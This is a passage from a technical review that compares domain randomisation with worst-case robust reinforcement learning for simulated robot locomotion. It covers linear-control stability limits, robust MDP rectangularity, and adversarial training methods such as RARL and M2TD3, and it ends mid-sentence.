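An environment's share of the buffer is proportional to how often the program draws it multiplied by its average episode length. Tanabe and colleagues leave out episode length when they derive M2TD3, their worst-case version of TD3. They treat a uniform draw from the buffer as if $\omega$ followed the distribution the program draws it from at the start of each episode. That is correct if average episode length is the same in every environment, as on HalfCheetah, but not on Hopper when the robot falls in some environments but not others.

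However, an environment's small share of transitions does not always distort the objective. Huang (2020) proved in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that weighting every time step equally gives the correct direction of improvement for average return if the data come from the current policy and the value estimates are undiscounted. The theorem extends to DR if one treats $\omega$ as a hidden part of the starting state and estimates values for the true $\omega$.

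Failing environments supply few steps, but much more reward depends on each one. At 3 points per step, an action that prevents a fall at step 50 preserves 2,850 points of reward from the remaining 950 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic assigns that reward a value of no more than 300 points, so discounting removes about nine tenths of the extra weight that would offset the small number of steps. Discounting reduces the value of a faster stride less, because more of that benefit comes within the next few steps.

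TD3 meets neither of Huang's conditions because it discounts rewards and reuses old data. Plain DR's critic also doesn't receive $\omega$. Training is therefore likely to give falls less weight than they have in the undiscounted average return. The size of this error is uncertain, and the ratio of 10% to 0.55% is not a good estimate of it.

The closest published tests change how much practice a hard case gets rather than how long its episodes last. In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) trained a simulated G1 humanoid to copy 40 recorded motion clips. One clip contained a floor roll followed by standing up, and only 0.6–1.5% of episodes started in the ten seconds before the hard part.

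| Training | Result on the difficult clip |
|---|---|
| This clip alone | No failures in 128 tests from iteration 1,250 onwards |
| All 40 clips | Failed 19% of tests at iteration 2,500 and 2.3% at 3,000 |
| All 40 clips, with 10% of starts just before the hard part | No failures in 256 tests between iterations 1,750 and 3,000 |

The policy could evidently learn the movement but needed more practice at it. However, each result comes from one training run, and the failure rate in the ordinary mix was already falling, so longer training might have had the same effect. Chen also found that extra practice took time to appear in the training data. When a failure was new, 18.2% of episodes started in the difficult window, but the window supplied only 2.5% of the states used to train the policy until the buffer had turned over, about 400 iterations later.

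*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) trained one policy on six MuJoCo robots, including Hopper, Walker and Ant. Its method, DRATS, samples tasks more often when their returns are further below a target. DRATS drew 40–70% of its training data from Ant for the first 50 million steps and learned the task, while uniform sampling and the other methods made no progress on it. In a separate comparison, changing how often each task was sampled required less data than sampling uniformly and changing each task's weight in the objective, which suggests that the amount of data from a task matters separately from its weight. However, the policy was given the robot's identity, so it didn't have to choose one action for several possible environments, as it would under DR.

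Researchers can also correct the imbalance when they draw batches. *MT-Opt* (2021), which teaches robots many tasks at once, gave each task an equal share of every batch and kept the ratio of successes to failures constant within each task. Performance improved substantially, but the team reports only the combined effect of the two changes. The imbalance also came from reusing episodes across tasks, not from early falls.

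Early termination can also improve the training data. *DeepMimic* (2018), a study of simulated characters, warns that without it, early training would mostly consist of characters struggling on the ground. The 50 steps before a fall are probably more useful than the 950 steps of lying down that would follow. Keeping episodes running after a fall would therefore give failing environments a larger share of the data without necessarily helping the policy.

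### Rare failures in safe reinforcement learning

In safe reinforcement learning, a policy has to earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as the number of safety violations, within a limit. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compared domain randomisation (DR) with safe reinforcement learning methods. DR trained on half of the test environments and earned 1.14 times the reward of standard safe reinforcement learning, but it met the safety limits in only 76% of test cases. Both methods that trained explicitly for robustness did better on safety. The paper suggests that DR's focus on average performance is the likely cause.

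Such violations can be concentrated in a small share of episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested policies on navigation tasks with many hazards and a cost limit of 25 per episode. On a task called PointPush1, one method had an average cost of 20, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204, which is 10.2 times the overall average.

Costs in these tasks can't be negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the mean cost. The extra 0.2 comes from rounding. A ratio this close to the maximum means that nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. The method already penalised high-cost outcomes and earned almost no reward on the task, so this was not a capable policy that failed only occasionally.

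The setting also differs from DR in that episodes varied in task layout rather than mass or friction, and the measure was a safety cost rather than a return. The result therefore supports the general point about averages but provides little evidence about how often DR policies fall.

Stronger penalties did not solve the problem on a similar task, PointGoal1. As Tetteh and Fleming increased them, reward approached zero while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. But on four walking and running tasks with speed limits, the same method kept that cost within the cost limit in all but one training run. The researchers suggest that a policy can control its worst episodes when safe episodes with high rewards are common. The type of task could also explain the difference, since at least one method met the cost limit on each locomotion task and none did on any navigation task.

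### When the average is a good target

If returns vary little across $\Omega$, raising the average enough also raises the worst return. Suppose a new policy's best and worst returns differ by at most $\delta$, so its worst return is at most $\delta$ below its average. If its average exceeds the old policy's by more than $\delta$, its worst return is above the old policy's average, and therefore above the old policy's worst return. For example, if the average rises from 2,500 to 2,700 and the new returns differ by at most 100, the new worst return is at least 2,600, while the old one was at most 2,500.

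A high average also limits the number of failures, even when returns vary widely. If returns cannot exceed 3,000 and the average is 2,972, at most $28/2{,}800 = 1\%$ of environments can have a return of 200 or less. Policy A is exactly at this limit. The calculation requires a known maximum return and does not identify which environments fail.

The average can also be what the user wants. Suppose a factory runs 1,000 robots whose properties follow the training distribution, and each robot's output is proportional to its return. Policy A produces more in total, and the factory can repair or replace the ten robots that fail. But someone who owns only one of those ten gets a return of 200 in every episode, because the robot's parameters don't change between runs. The benchmarks' uniform distributions also weight every value in a chosen range equally, which may not match how often real robots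 have those values.

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. They consider maximising the average desirable when average performance in training is known to carry over to the test environment, or when engineers can check that it does. They consider it unacceptable when engineers can't test the policy sufficiently and safety or regulation requires good performance in environments that have little weight in the average.

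There is also a theoretical case for averaging in linear quadratic control. Fujinami and colleagues studied engineers who estimate an unknown system from $N$ experiments and then design a controller. DR averages over a range around the estimate, while robust control prepares for the worst system in that range. Both have an excess cost that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but with different leading terms, leaving constants aside:

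$$\text{DR: } \frac{\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}, \qquad \text{robust control: } \frac{d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert}{N}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of unknown parameters, $F$ measures how much the experiments reveal about them, and $H$ measures how much errors in the estimates raise the cost. DR's term sums the contributions from the different directions of error, whereas the robust term is in effect $d$ times the contribution from the worst direction. DR's rate is the best any method can achieve with plenty of data. With little data, robust control has the advantage because it can stabilise the system from a rough estimate.

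This result depends on a range that narrows as data accumulate, whereas the robot benchmarks use fixed, wide ranges. Wide ranges can make even the best average hard to reach. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient-based training finds the controller with the best average performance across a set of sampled linear systems, but the proof requires the systems to be sufficiently similar.

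Focusing on the worst outcomes can also make it harder to find a good policy. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) tested a controller that doesn't train a policy but plans as it runs, trying out actions in several randomised simulators. On Push-T, a pushing task, judging each plan by its worst simulated result generally performed worst, and performance fell as the number of simulators grew. Averaging the results did better, and judging plans by their best result did better still. The paper suggests that good plans are rare in tasks with a lot of contact, so even a single success helps show where to search.

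*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) found a related problem when training a four-legged robot with randomised joint settings and sensor noise. Two methods that directly optimised CVaR at 25% tended to learn less from successful runs because they gave less weight to high-return episodes.

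## Why unstable systems are hard for one policy to cover

For a robot that must keep correcting its balance, there may be no policy like B, which survives in every environment and gives up only a little speed. The actions that keep one version of the robot upright can topple another, so optimising for the worst case instead of the average may only change which versions fall.

### One gain for a range of systems

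A system is *open-loop unstable* if it moves away from its operating point when the controller does nothing. A pole balanced on its end is open-loop unstable because gravity turns a small tilt into a larger one, whereas a pole hanging from a hinge is stable because it swings back and settles.

The simplest model has a single number as its state. Let $x$ be the deviation from the balance point, such as the tilt of a pole, and let $u$ be the action:

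$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t.$$

Without control, each step multiplies the deviation by $a$, so the system is unstable if $|a| > 1$. The number $b$, which is positive here, measures how much effect an action has. A heavy robot has a lower $b$ than a light one.

A memoryless linear controller sets $u_t = -k x_t$, where $k$ is its *gain*. Substituting this gives $x_{t+1} = (a - bk)x_t$, so the deviation shrinks only if $|a - bk| < 1$, which means

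$$\frac{a-1}{b} < k < \frac{a+1}{b}.$$

Below this range, the corrections are too weak to stop the deviation from growing, while above it each correction overshoots and leaves a larger deviation on the other side.

Now suppose that $b$ can lie anywhere from $b_{\min}$ to $b_{\max}$, and $a$ is above 1. The gain has to be high enough for the system with the weakest actions and low enough for the one with the strongest. Such a gain exists only if

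$$\frac{b_{\max}}{b_{\min}} < \frac{a+1}{a-1}.$$

| $a$ | Limit on $b_{\max}/b_{\min}$ |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

The faster the system diverges, the less variation in $b$ one gain can handle. A stable system ($|a| < 1$) has no such limit, because $k = 0$ keeps it stable for every $b$. That gain may perform poorly, but training can start from it safely in every environment.

If $b$ is known to be 1 and $a$ varies instead, one gain $k$ can stabilise the system across any range of $a$ narrower than 2, since $a - k$ has to stay between −1 and 1.

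The value of $a$ also depends on how often the controller can act. When a pole a metre long falls, its deviation grows at a rate of roughly 3 per second. At that rate, $a$ would be about 1.02 over the 8 milliseconds between actions of Hopper's policy, which gives a very loose limit of 83. But if the only useful correction came once per hop, every 0.3 seconds, $a$ would be about 2.5 and the limit only 2.4. Frequent control therefore makes a wide range much easier to cover, provided that each action can change the robot's motion.

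### When no gain covers the range

Suppose $a = 2$ and $b$ is uniform between 1 and 4. The largest $b$ is 4 times the smallest, which exceeds the limit of 3, so every gain fails for some values of $b$.

A gain $k$ stabilises the systems with $b$ between $1/k$ and $3/k$. At $k = 0.75$ this covers $b$ from 1.33 to 4, which is 89% of the range and the most that any gain can cover. If survival scores 1 and failure scores 0, a learner that maximises the average will therefore choose $k = 0.75$. This gain fails on the remaining 11%, which are the systems with the lowest $b$, where actions have the least effect.

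Maximising the worst-case score does not help choose a gain here, because the minimum score is 0 for every gain. Even $k = 0$, which fails everywhere, ties with $k = 0.75$.

Episode length is more informative because some failures take longer than others. Suppose $x$ starts at 0.01, the robot falls when $x$ reaches 1 in either direction, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Gain | Share of range stabilised | Average episode length | Shortest episode |
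|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 89% | About 900 | 21 |
| 0.80 | 83% | About 850 | 26 |

A gain of 0.80 has the best worst case of any fixed gain. Compared with 0.75, it adds five steps to the shortest episode but shortens the average episode by about 50. It also leaves systems unstable at both ends of the range instead of one. Although the worst-case score is higher, the hardest systems still fall, only slightly later.

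### How memory extends the range

A controller that also uses the previous state can cover the whole range in this example. One that works is

$$u_t = -0.9x_t - 0.2x_{t-1}.$$

If the gains are $k_0$ and $k_1$, the system becomes $x_{t+1} = (a - bk_0)x_t - bk_1x_{t-1}$, and its deviation dies out if $|bk_1| < 1$ and $|a - bk_0| < 1 + bk_1$. For $a = 2$, gains of 0.9 and 0.2 satisfy both conditions for every $b$ between about 0.91 and 4.29. The best choice of gains raises the limit on $b_{\max}/b_{\min}$ from $(a+1)/(a-1)$ to $(a+3)/(a-1)$, or from 3 to 5 when $a = 2$.

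Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example in which $b = 1$ and $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. These values are 2.2 apart, so no single gain on the current deviation stabilises both systems, but $u_t = -0.21x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous deviation, does. The previous deviation usually has the same sign as the current one when $a$ is positive and the opposite sign when $a$ is negative, so this rule pushes in the right direction in both systems.

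A nonlinear controller with memory can calculate $b$ from the effect of its last action, as in the earlier example of the cart of unknown mass. Suppose $a = 2$, the deviation is 1 and the controller applies $u = -0.75$. If the next deviation is 1.25, then $b = (1.25 - 2)/(-0.75) = 1$, and the controller can switch to the ideal gain for that system, $k = a/b = 2$. The first action increased the deviation but let the controller identify the system. On a real robot, noise would make the estimate less exact, and the controller would have to estimate $b$ before the robot fell.

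Fujinami and colleagues also consider $x_{t+1} = x_t + bu_t$ plus noise, where $b$ is either 1.1 or −1.1, so the same action has opposite effects in the two systems. No linear controller stabilises both, however much history it uses. A nonlinear controller could test the sign of $b$ by applying a small input and measuring which way the state moves.

There is also no general way to calculate how much memory a set of systems needs. Fujinami and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Blondel and Gevers that it is undecidable whether one controller can stabilise every system in a set of three or more linear systems. The method used by Fujinami and colleagues starts without memory and adds one earlier state at a time until training succeeds.

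The experiment trained one controller to balance ten simulated pendulums upright, with mass and length each drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 5. The effect of a given torque is proportional to $1/(m\ell^2)$, so it can vary by a factor of 1,000. The average cost fell substantially only once the controller used the current state and the four before it. With fewer states, the controller's gains grew rapidly as training approached the full problem, which suggests that the systems were hard to stabilise together.

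A more flexible controller can be harder to train. When $a$ was 2 or −2, a controller that used the last five states reached a cost of 5.1, while a more general controller with internal memory reached 21.8. The general controller could represent the better solution, but training didn't find it. Adding memory to a DR policy may make it similarly hard to train, although a neural network trained by reinforcement learning is a very different case.

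### Averaging when failure has infinite cost

The linear quadratic control objective is infinite for any system the controller leaves unstable, so minimising its average requires stabilising every sampled system, if a single controller can do so. Capped episodic returns don't require this, because failing on one system lowers the average return by only a limited amount.

The quadratic cost also rises steeply before a system becomes unstable. If each step adds noise with a variance of 1, the long-run mean squared deviation is

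$$\frac{1}{1-(a-bk)^2}.$$

This is 5.3 when $a - bk$ is 0.9, about 50 when it is 0.99 and about 500 when it is 0.999. Averaging therefore favours gains that keep every system well away from instability.

Discounting weakens this effect. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the cost is finite whenever $|a - bk| < 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the usual value in the robot benchmarks, the limit is about 1.005, so a deviation that doubles every 140 steps can still have a finite cost.

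The weaker limit is useful at the start of training, when no stabilising controller is available. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami and colleagues begin with a discount factor low enough that a gain of zero has a finite cost. They improve the gain, raise the discount factor a little and repeat until the factor reaches 1.

In the example with $a = 2$ and $b$ between 1 and 4, this process would stall at a discount factor of about 0.69. The only gain with a finite cost would then be close to 0.80, the same gain that gave the longest worst-case episode. When a range is almost too wide for one controller, averaging an unbounded cost can therefore lead to nearly the same gain as optimising for the worst case. The 2026 method adds memory when the process stalls in this way.

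#### How similar the systems have to be

The convergence proof in the 2025 paper requires the systems to be extremely similar. Even with the most favourable constants, the matrices describing any two of them can differ by at most about 0.000002 in matrix norm. This condition is sufficient for convergence but probably much stricter than necessary. In the paper's main simulations, training converged even though pendulum mass and length varied by 25% either way. The researchers found no case where large differences between systems prevented convergence, unless no single controller could stabilise them all.

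The method was also tested on a real pendulum attached to a motorised arm. The pendulum's true mass was 0.024 and its length 0.129, but the controllers were designed from deliberately poor estimates of 0.05 and 0.2. One controller treated these estimates as exact, and the other was designed with domain randomisation over masses of 0.02–0.08 and lengths of 0.1–0.3.

| Result over ten trials | Estimates treated as exact | DR |
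|---|---|---|
| Pendulum upright and arm near the centre for 10 seconds | 0 | 9 |
| Pendulum upright but arm too far from the centre | 9 | 1 |
| Pendulum not held upright | 1 | 0 |

The DR controller's four gains were only 11–29% larger. In both cases, a separate controller swung the pendulum up, and the controller being tested took over only when the pendulum was within 20 degrees of upright. The test is good evidence that DR can compensate for a poor estimate when one gain suits the whole range, but it covers only one physical pendulum.

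These experiments mostly use a fixed sample of systems, whereas robot policies are usually trained on new systems drawn during training. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that training can also converge when it draws a new batch of systems for every update. For the same amount of computation, this gave better and more consistent controllers than a fixed sample. The proof again requires the systems to be very similar and the starting gain to stabilise all of them. Without these conditions, a noisy estimate of the average gradient could move the controller to a gain that leaves some systems unstable.

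#### Keeping every system stable during training

Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, deal with this danger by limiting the size of each update. They assume that at least one gain stabilises every system in the distribution and that training starts from a gain that stabilises the whole sample. In each round, their algorithm calculates the long-run costs and deviations of every sampled system under the current gain. It then finds the gain that would be best if those quantities stayed the same, and moves part of the way towards it.

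A small example shows how a full step with their formula can make a system unstable. Let $a = 2$, let $b$ be either 1 or 2.5, and give squared deviations and squared actions equal weight in the cost. Gains between 1.0 and 1.2 stabilise both systems. At a starting gain of 1.01, the system with $b = 1$ is close to instability and has by far the higher cost, so it largely determines the step. A full step would move the gain to about 1.97, which would suit that system but make the other one unstable. Moving only 10% of the way gives a gain of 1.11, which stabilises both.

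Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie prove that a small enough step keeps every sampled system stable. With suitable smoothness, the gains approach points where the average cost has zero gradient. Under a further condition, gradient dominance, they converge exponentially to the best gain. Stability is guaranteed only for the sampled systems, so another system drawn from the same range could still be unstable.

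One experiment used 50 simulated pendulums whose mass and length varied by up to 25% either way. Each update changed the controller gains by 10% of the full step. From one starting point, the gains moved almost straight to the optimum. From another, close to the edge of the stable region, they moved away from the edge before turning towards the optimum. Both runs started with gains that already stabilised the sampled pendulums, and finding such gains is often the hardest part.

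#### When the range comes from data

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, by Fujinami and colleagues, studies ranges that engineers estimate from experiments. It shows that domain randomisation improves at the best possible rate when there is plenty of data, assuming that the distribution is centred on the estimate and the range is already small.

In one of their examples, the true value of $a$ is 1.05, the estimate is 1.01, and the objective penalises actions heavily. The best controller for the estimate multiplies the true system's deviation by $1.05 - 0.0424 \approx 1.008$ per step, so a 4% error in the estimate is enough to leave the true system unstable. Robust control over any range between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true value would stabilise it, because one gain can stabilise every system in that interval.

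The researchers could not prove a similar advantage for domain randomisation with little data, because they could not rule out a controller that does well over most of a wide range of systems but very badly near the true one. The same weakness allows policy A to have the higher average.

Results were more encouraging in simulations of a slightly unstable system with three state variables. DR and robust control both stabilised it with fewer experiments than a controller that treated the estimate as exact, and DR's cost then fell faster than robust control's. These results are medians over 500 repetitions.

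In a second simulation, a controller balanced a pendulum by planning ahead, and DR averaged the cost of each plan over 15 sampled pendulums. DR again did better than relying on the estimate when data were scarce. Here, however, the cost was fixed at 50 per step once the pendulum tilted more than 45 degrees, so the average no longer became infinite if one sampled pendulum fell. In this respect, the simulation is closer to the robot benchmarks.

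### Falls and instability in the simulated robots

The effect of early termination appears on the simulated robots even when the physical parameters don't vary. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) tested a more cautious way to update policies. Before each update, their method finds a small change to the policy that should make it worse, then calculates the direction of improvement from that worse policy. In a simplified analysis, this gives more weight to rare actions with bad outcomes and less to rare actions with good ones.

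With PPO at the default settings, the method reduced early terminations on Walker and Ant and helped the policies learn from less data, but it made little difference on HalfCheetah. The researchers think this is because falls cut episodes short on Walker and Ant, creating a tail of very low returns, while HalfCheetah has no equivalent failure.

The contrast fits that explanation, but the three robots also differ in shape and reward, and the experiment did not test the same robot with and without termination. It also looked at failures during training in one environment rather than a DR policy's failures across many. In a related test that counted each fall as a safety violation, the 95th percentile on Walker stayed near one fall per episode, so at least about one in 20 episodes still ended in a fall.

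Researchers sometimes use "unstable" for any task where a policy can fall or score very badly. The simulated robots show why it helps to separate instability from termination:

| Task | Needs constant correction to stay up | Leaving the height or angle limits ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Yes | Yes |
| Hopper | Yes | Yes |
| Walker | Yes | Yes |
| Ant | No, when standing still | Yes |
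| HalfCheetah | No, when standing still | No |
| HumanoidStandup | Yes, once upright | No |

Ant can stand without active balancing because its four legs give it a wide base, whereas Hopper collapses if the policy applies no torque. An Ant policy that applies no torque can collect about 1,000 points, much as $k = 0$ is a safe choice for a stable linear system. Ant's episodes end early mainly because of the policy's own actions, such as launching the torso above the height limit.

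HumanoidStandup is nearly the opposite case, because standing upright takes constant correction but a robot that loses its balance can try again. Instability therefore lowers the return without causing a catastrophic failure. The linear examples apply most directly to InvertedPendulum, Hopper and Walker, where the robot needs constant correction and a fall ends the episode.

### Where the linear analogy stops

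Neural network policies are nonlinear, so they can use different gains in different states. This can let them survive where every fixed gain fails, even without memory. For example, in the earlier system with $a = 2$ and $b$ between 1 and 4, starting from $x = 0.01$, the policy could use a gain of 1.2 while the deviation is at most 0.1 and 0.5 when it is larger.

The deviation shrinks if $b$ is below 2.5, but if $b$ is above 2.5, the policy overcorrects and the deviation grows until it passes 0.1, when the lower gain brings it back. The deviation never exceeds 0.28, so the robot stays up for every $b$ in the range. But if a push takes the deviation past 0.1 while $b$ is below 2, the lower gain is too weak to stop it growing, and the robot falls.

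The ratio $(a+1)/(a-1)$ is therefore a limit on fixed gains and doesn't prove that a DR policy must fail on Hopper or Walker. The example also shows that a policy can avoid falling without settling at one balance point. A running robot never settles at one because it repeats a stride.

Contact with the floor further weakens the analogy. While Hopper is in the air, its joint torques can change its posture but can't push against the ground to change its path. This makes $b$ effectively zero for some corrections. The robot may have to wait until it lands to make them, so the time between useful corrections can matter more than the 8 milliseconds between actions.

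Friction also differs from $b$ because it sets a maximum sideways force, roughly the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot down. Raising the friction may change nothing if a stride stays below that maximum, but once a stride reaches it, the foot slips and a stronger push may not help. A tenfold range of friction can therefore contain a wide band where one policy works unchanged and a narrow band where it suddenly fails.

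Limits on force can also make recovery impossible for every policy. In the scalar model with $a$ above 1, suppose that actions can't exceed $U$ in either direction. Once the deviation is greater than

$$\frac{bU}{a-1},$$

even the strongest correction leaves it larger than before. Neither memory nor exact knowledge of $b$ would help from that point. Earlier action might still prevent the system from reaching it.

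A fall at one parameter value can therefore mean that one policy can't cover the whole range or that no policy can succeed at that value. Training a policy at that value alone can help distinguish the two. If this policy succeeds, the environment is solvable and the difficulty is covering it together with the others. If it fails, the environment may be impossible, or training may have missed a policy that works.

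## The worst-case training methods it is compared with

Worst-case methods replace DR's average over the uncertainty set with a minimum:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\omega\in\Omega} J(\pi,\omega).$$

Under this objective, the slower but reliable policy B from the earlier example beats policy A. The objective is difficult to optimise because the worst $\omega$ depends on the policy, so it can change as the policy learns. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they search for the worst $\omega$ and whether they let $\omega$ change during an episode.

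### A fixed parameter or a changing one

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, with one set of probabilities that link each state and action to the next state. A *robust MDP* has a range of possible transition probabilities, and a policy's value is its return under the worst of them. The classical way to calculate this value is the *robust Bellman update*, which for a given policy is

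$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min_{\omega\in\Omega}\, \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'))\,\right].$$

Under standard continuity conditions, repeating the update converges to a single answer. But Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, point out that this answer is not always the true worst-case return. Each update minimises over $\omega$ separately, so $\omega$ can take a different value at every step.

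For example, a hypothetical robot could cross a floor by pushing off, which works best with good grip, and then sliding, which works best on a slippery surface. It could also shuffle across slowly.

| | Good grip | Slippery | Worst fixed floor | Worst floor at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push and slide | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Shuffle | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 | 6 |

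If the floor stays the same for the whole episode, pushing and sliding has a better worst case than shuffling. The robust update selects shuffling because it allows the floor to be slippery during the push and grippy during the slide. As a result, the robot earns half as much reward on either real floor.

In the benchmarks, $\omega$ is constant within an episode, so training against an $\omega$ that changes during the episode means solving a harder problem than the one in the test.

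### Rectangularity

The fixed and changing versions give the same worst-case value if the set of transition probabilities is *rectangular*. The most common form is *sa-rectangularity*. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) explains that this form lets an adversary choose the worst transitions independently for each state-action pair. One fixed list of worst choices is then as harmful as any that changes over time.

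A weaker form, *s-rectangularity*, still allows independent choices across states, but each choice has to cover all the actions in that state. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review, finds that s-rectangularity generally leads to less cautious policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, connects sa-rectangular sets with games of perfect information, where the adversary moves after seeing the action, and s-rectangular sets with games where both sides move at once.

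Uncertainty sets defined by physical parameters aren't rectangular, because a parameter such as friction has the same value in every state. An adversary that picks a friction of 0.4 can't switch to 2.0 a moment later. Zouitine and colleagues describe their benchmark's uncertainty sets as non-rectangular for this kind of reason. Using the robust update on these sets in effect expands them to include floors whose friction changes between strides. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) attributes the caution of the resulting policies to these sudden changes, and instead limits how fast the parameters can change (covered in a later section).

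Researchers assume rectangularity mostly because it makes the calculation manageable. Without it, even approximating the worst-case return of a single policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. That result matters less for robots with one to three uncertain parameters, because researchers can estimate a policy's worst case by testing it on a grid of parameter values. Training the policy is harder, because its worst parameter value keeps changing as it learns.

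The convergence guarantee also weakens when a neural network replaces a table of values. Li, Hu and colleagues note that the robust update can then diverge, even with a linear approximation. Their algorithm avoids divergence on continuous states, but it needs a rectangular set and a finite number of actions, and the benchmark robots' actions are continuous torques. The methods below are therefore heuristics on these tasks.

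### RARL, NR-MDP and M3DDPG

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains an adversary to push the robot. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reasoned that an error in mass or friction acts like an extra force, so a policy that withstands harmful forces should also withstand such errors. On Hopper, the adversary pushes the foot and receives the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. Masses and friction stay at their defaults throughout. The resulting policies performed better at other masses and frictions than policies trained without an adversary, but the paper doesn't compare them with DR. The force must be limited because too strong an adversary makes learning unstable. For their benchmark, Tanabe and colleagues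 had the adversary choose $\omega$ instead of a force and used DDPG as the learning algorithm.

In a noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary interferes with the policy's actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), Tessler, Efroni and Mannor had the robot execute $0.9a + 0.1\bar a$, where $a$ is the policy's action and $\bar a$ is the adversary's. They compare this to uncertainty about mass, since a heavier robot behaves as if something were pushing against it. Engineers need to choose only the mixing weight, not a range for each parameter. But at full torque, this adversary can weaken an action by at most 20%, a small disturbance compared with a pole whose mass can vary by a factor of 31. The method improved on ordinary DDPG in most of the tasks they tried, although small changes to its settings could radically change the results.

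M3DDPG (Minimax Multi-agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) comes from tasks with several learning agents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, trained each agent as if the others would act as harmfully as possible. Finding the most harmful actions exactly is too expensive, so the algorithm takes one gradient step towards them, and *ROMAX* (2021) notes that this may find only a locally bad choice. Tanabe and colleagues applied the method to single robots by treating $\omega$ as the other agent's action. The critic's target becomes

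$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\omega'\in\Omega} Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega').$$

This target assumes that $\omega$ will switch to its worst value at the next step, as in the example of the changing floor. Tanabe and colleagues think this excess caution explains the method's low scores on their tasks.

### Why alternating training can diverge

Tanabe and colleagues use a simple function to show what can go wrong with RARL's alternating updates:

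$$f(x,y) = y^2 - x^2 + \alpha xy.$$

Let $x$ represent the policy, chosen to maximise $f$, and $y$ the adversary, chosen to minimise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither side can improve. For a given $y$, the best $x$ is $\alpha y/2$, and for a given $x$, the best $y$ is $-\alpha x/2$. If the two sides take turns moving all the way to their best responses, each round multiplies $y$ by $-\alpha^2/4$, so the values grow without limit when $\alpha > 2$.

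If $\alpha = 3$ and $y$ starts at 1, the sequence is $x = 1.5$, $y = -2.25$, $x \approx -3.4$, $y \approx 5.1$. Each side responds perfectly to the other's last move, but both get further from the solution.

Small simultaneous steps avoid this. Suppose $x$ moves up its gradient and $y$ moves down its own at the same time, with step size $\lambda$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \lambda(-2x + \alpha y), \qquad y \leftarrow y - \lambda(2y + \alpha x).$$

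The distance from the solution shrinks whenever $\lambda < 4/(4+\alpha^2)$. For $\alpha = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it shrinks by about 15% per step. But if the function were only $\alpha xy$, without the squared terms, every simultaneous step would increase the distance. A neural network's objective could resemble either case.

The example also overstates the danger for RARL, which normally stops each phase long before a perfect response. Tanabe and colleagues accept that stopping early would help, but they point out that RARL's critic doesn't receive $\omega$, so its estimates become outdated whenever the adversary changes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that RARL can be unstable even on linear quadratic problems.

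The adversary can also learn faster than the policy and apply forces too strong for the policy to learn from. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by scoring the adversary on the cost it causes divided by the squared size of its disturbances. If a force of 1 causes a cost of 10 and a force of 3 causes a cost of 60, the scores are 10 and about 6.7, so the adversary learns to use the smaller force.

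### How M2TD3 searches for the worst parameter

M2TD3 adds a search for the worst $\omega$ to TD3. It keeps several candidate values at once, five by default:

```
draw 5 candidate parameter values uniformly from Ω

repeat until the training steps run out:
    draw ω for the episode: uniformly at first, later near the candidates
    at each step of the episode:
        act, then store (s, a, r, s', fell or not, ω) in the buffer
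        update both critics
        on every second step:
            find the candidate with the lowest average critic estimate
            change the policy to raise that estimate
            change the candidate to lower it
            replace candidates that are too close together or rarely the worst
```

The critic is $Q(s,a,\omega)$, and its target for a stored transition is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega),$$

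with the same $\omega$ on both sides. It therefore estimates the return in one environment whose parameters stay fixed. In the earlier example of the leaning Hopper, DR's policy shifts towards the strong push because its critic averages over the two floors. M2TD3's critic can rate each push on each floor separately, and if the slippery floor is the worst candidate, the policy shifts towards the gentle push.

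To find the worst candidate, the program takes a batch of $M = 100$ states from the buffer and calculates

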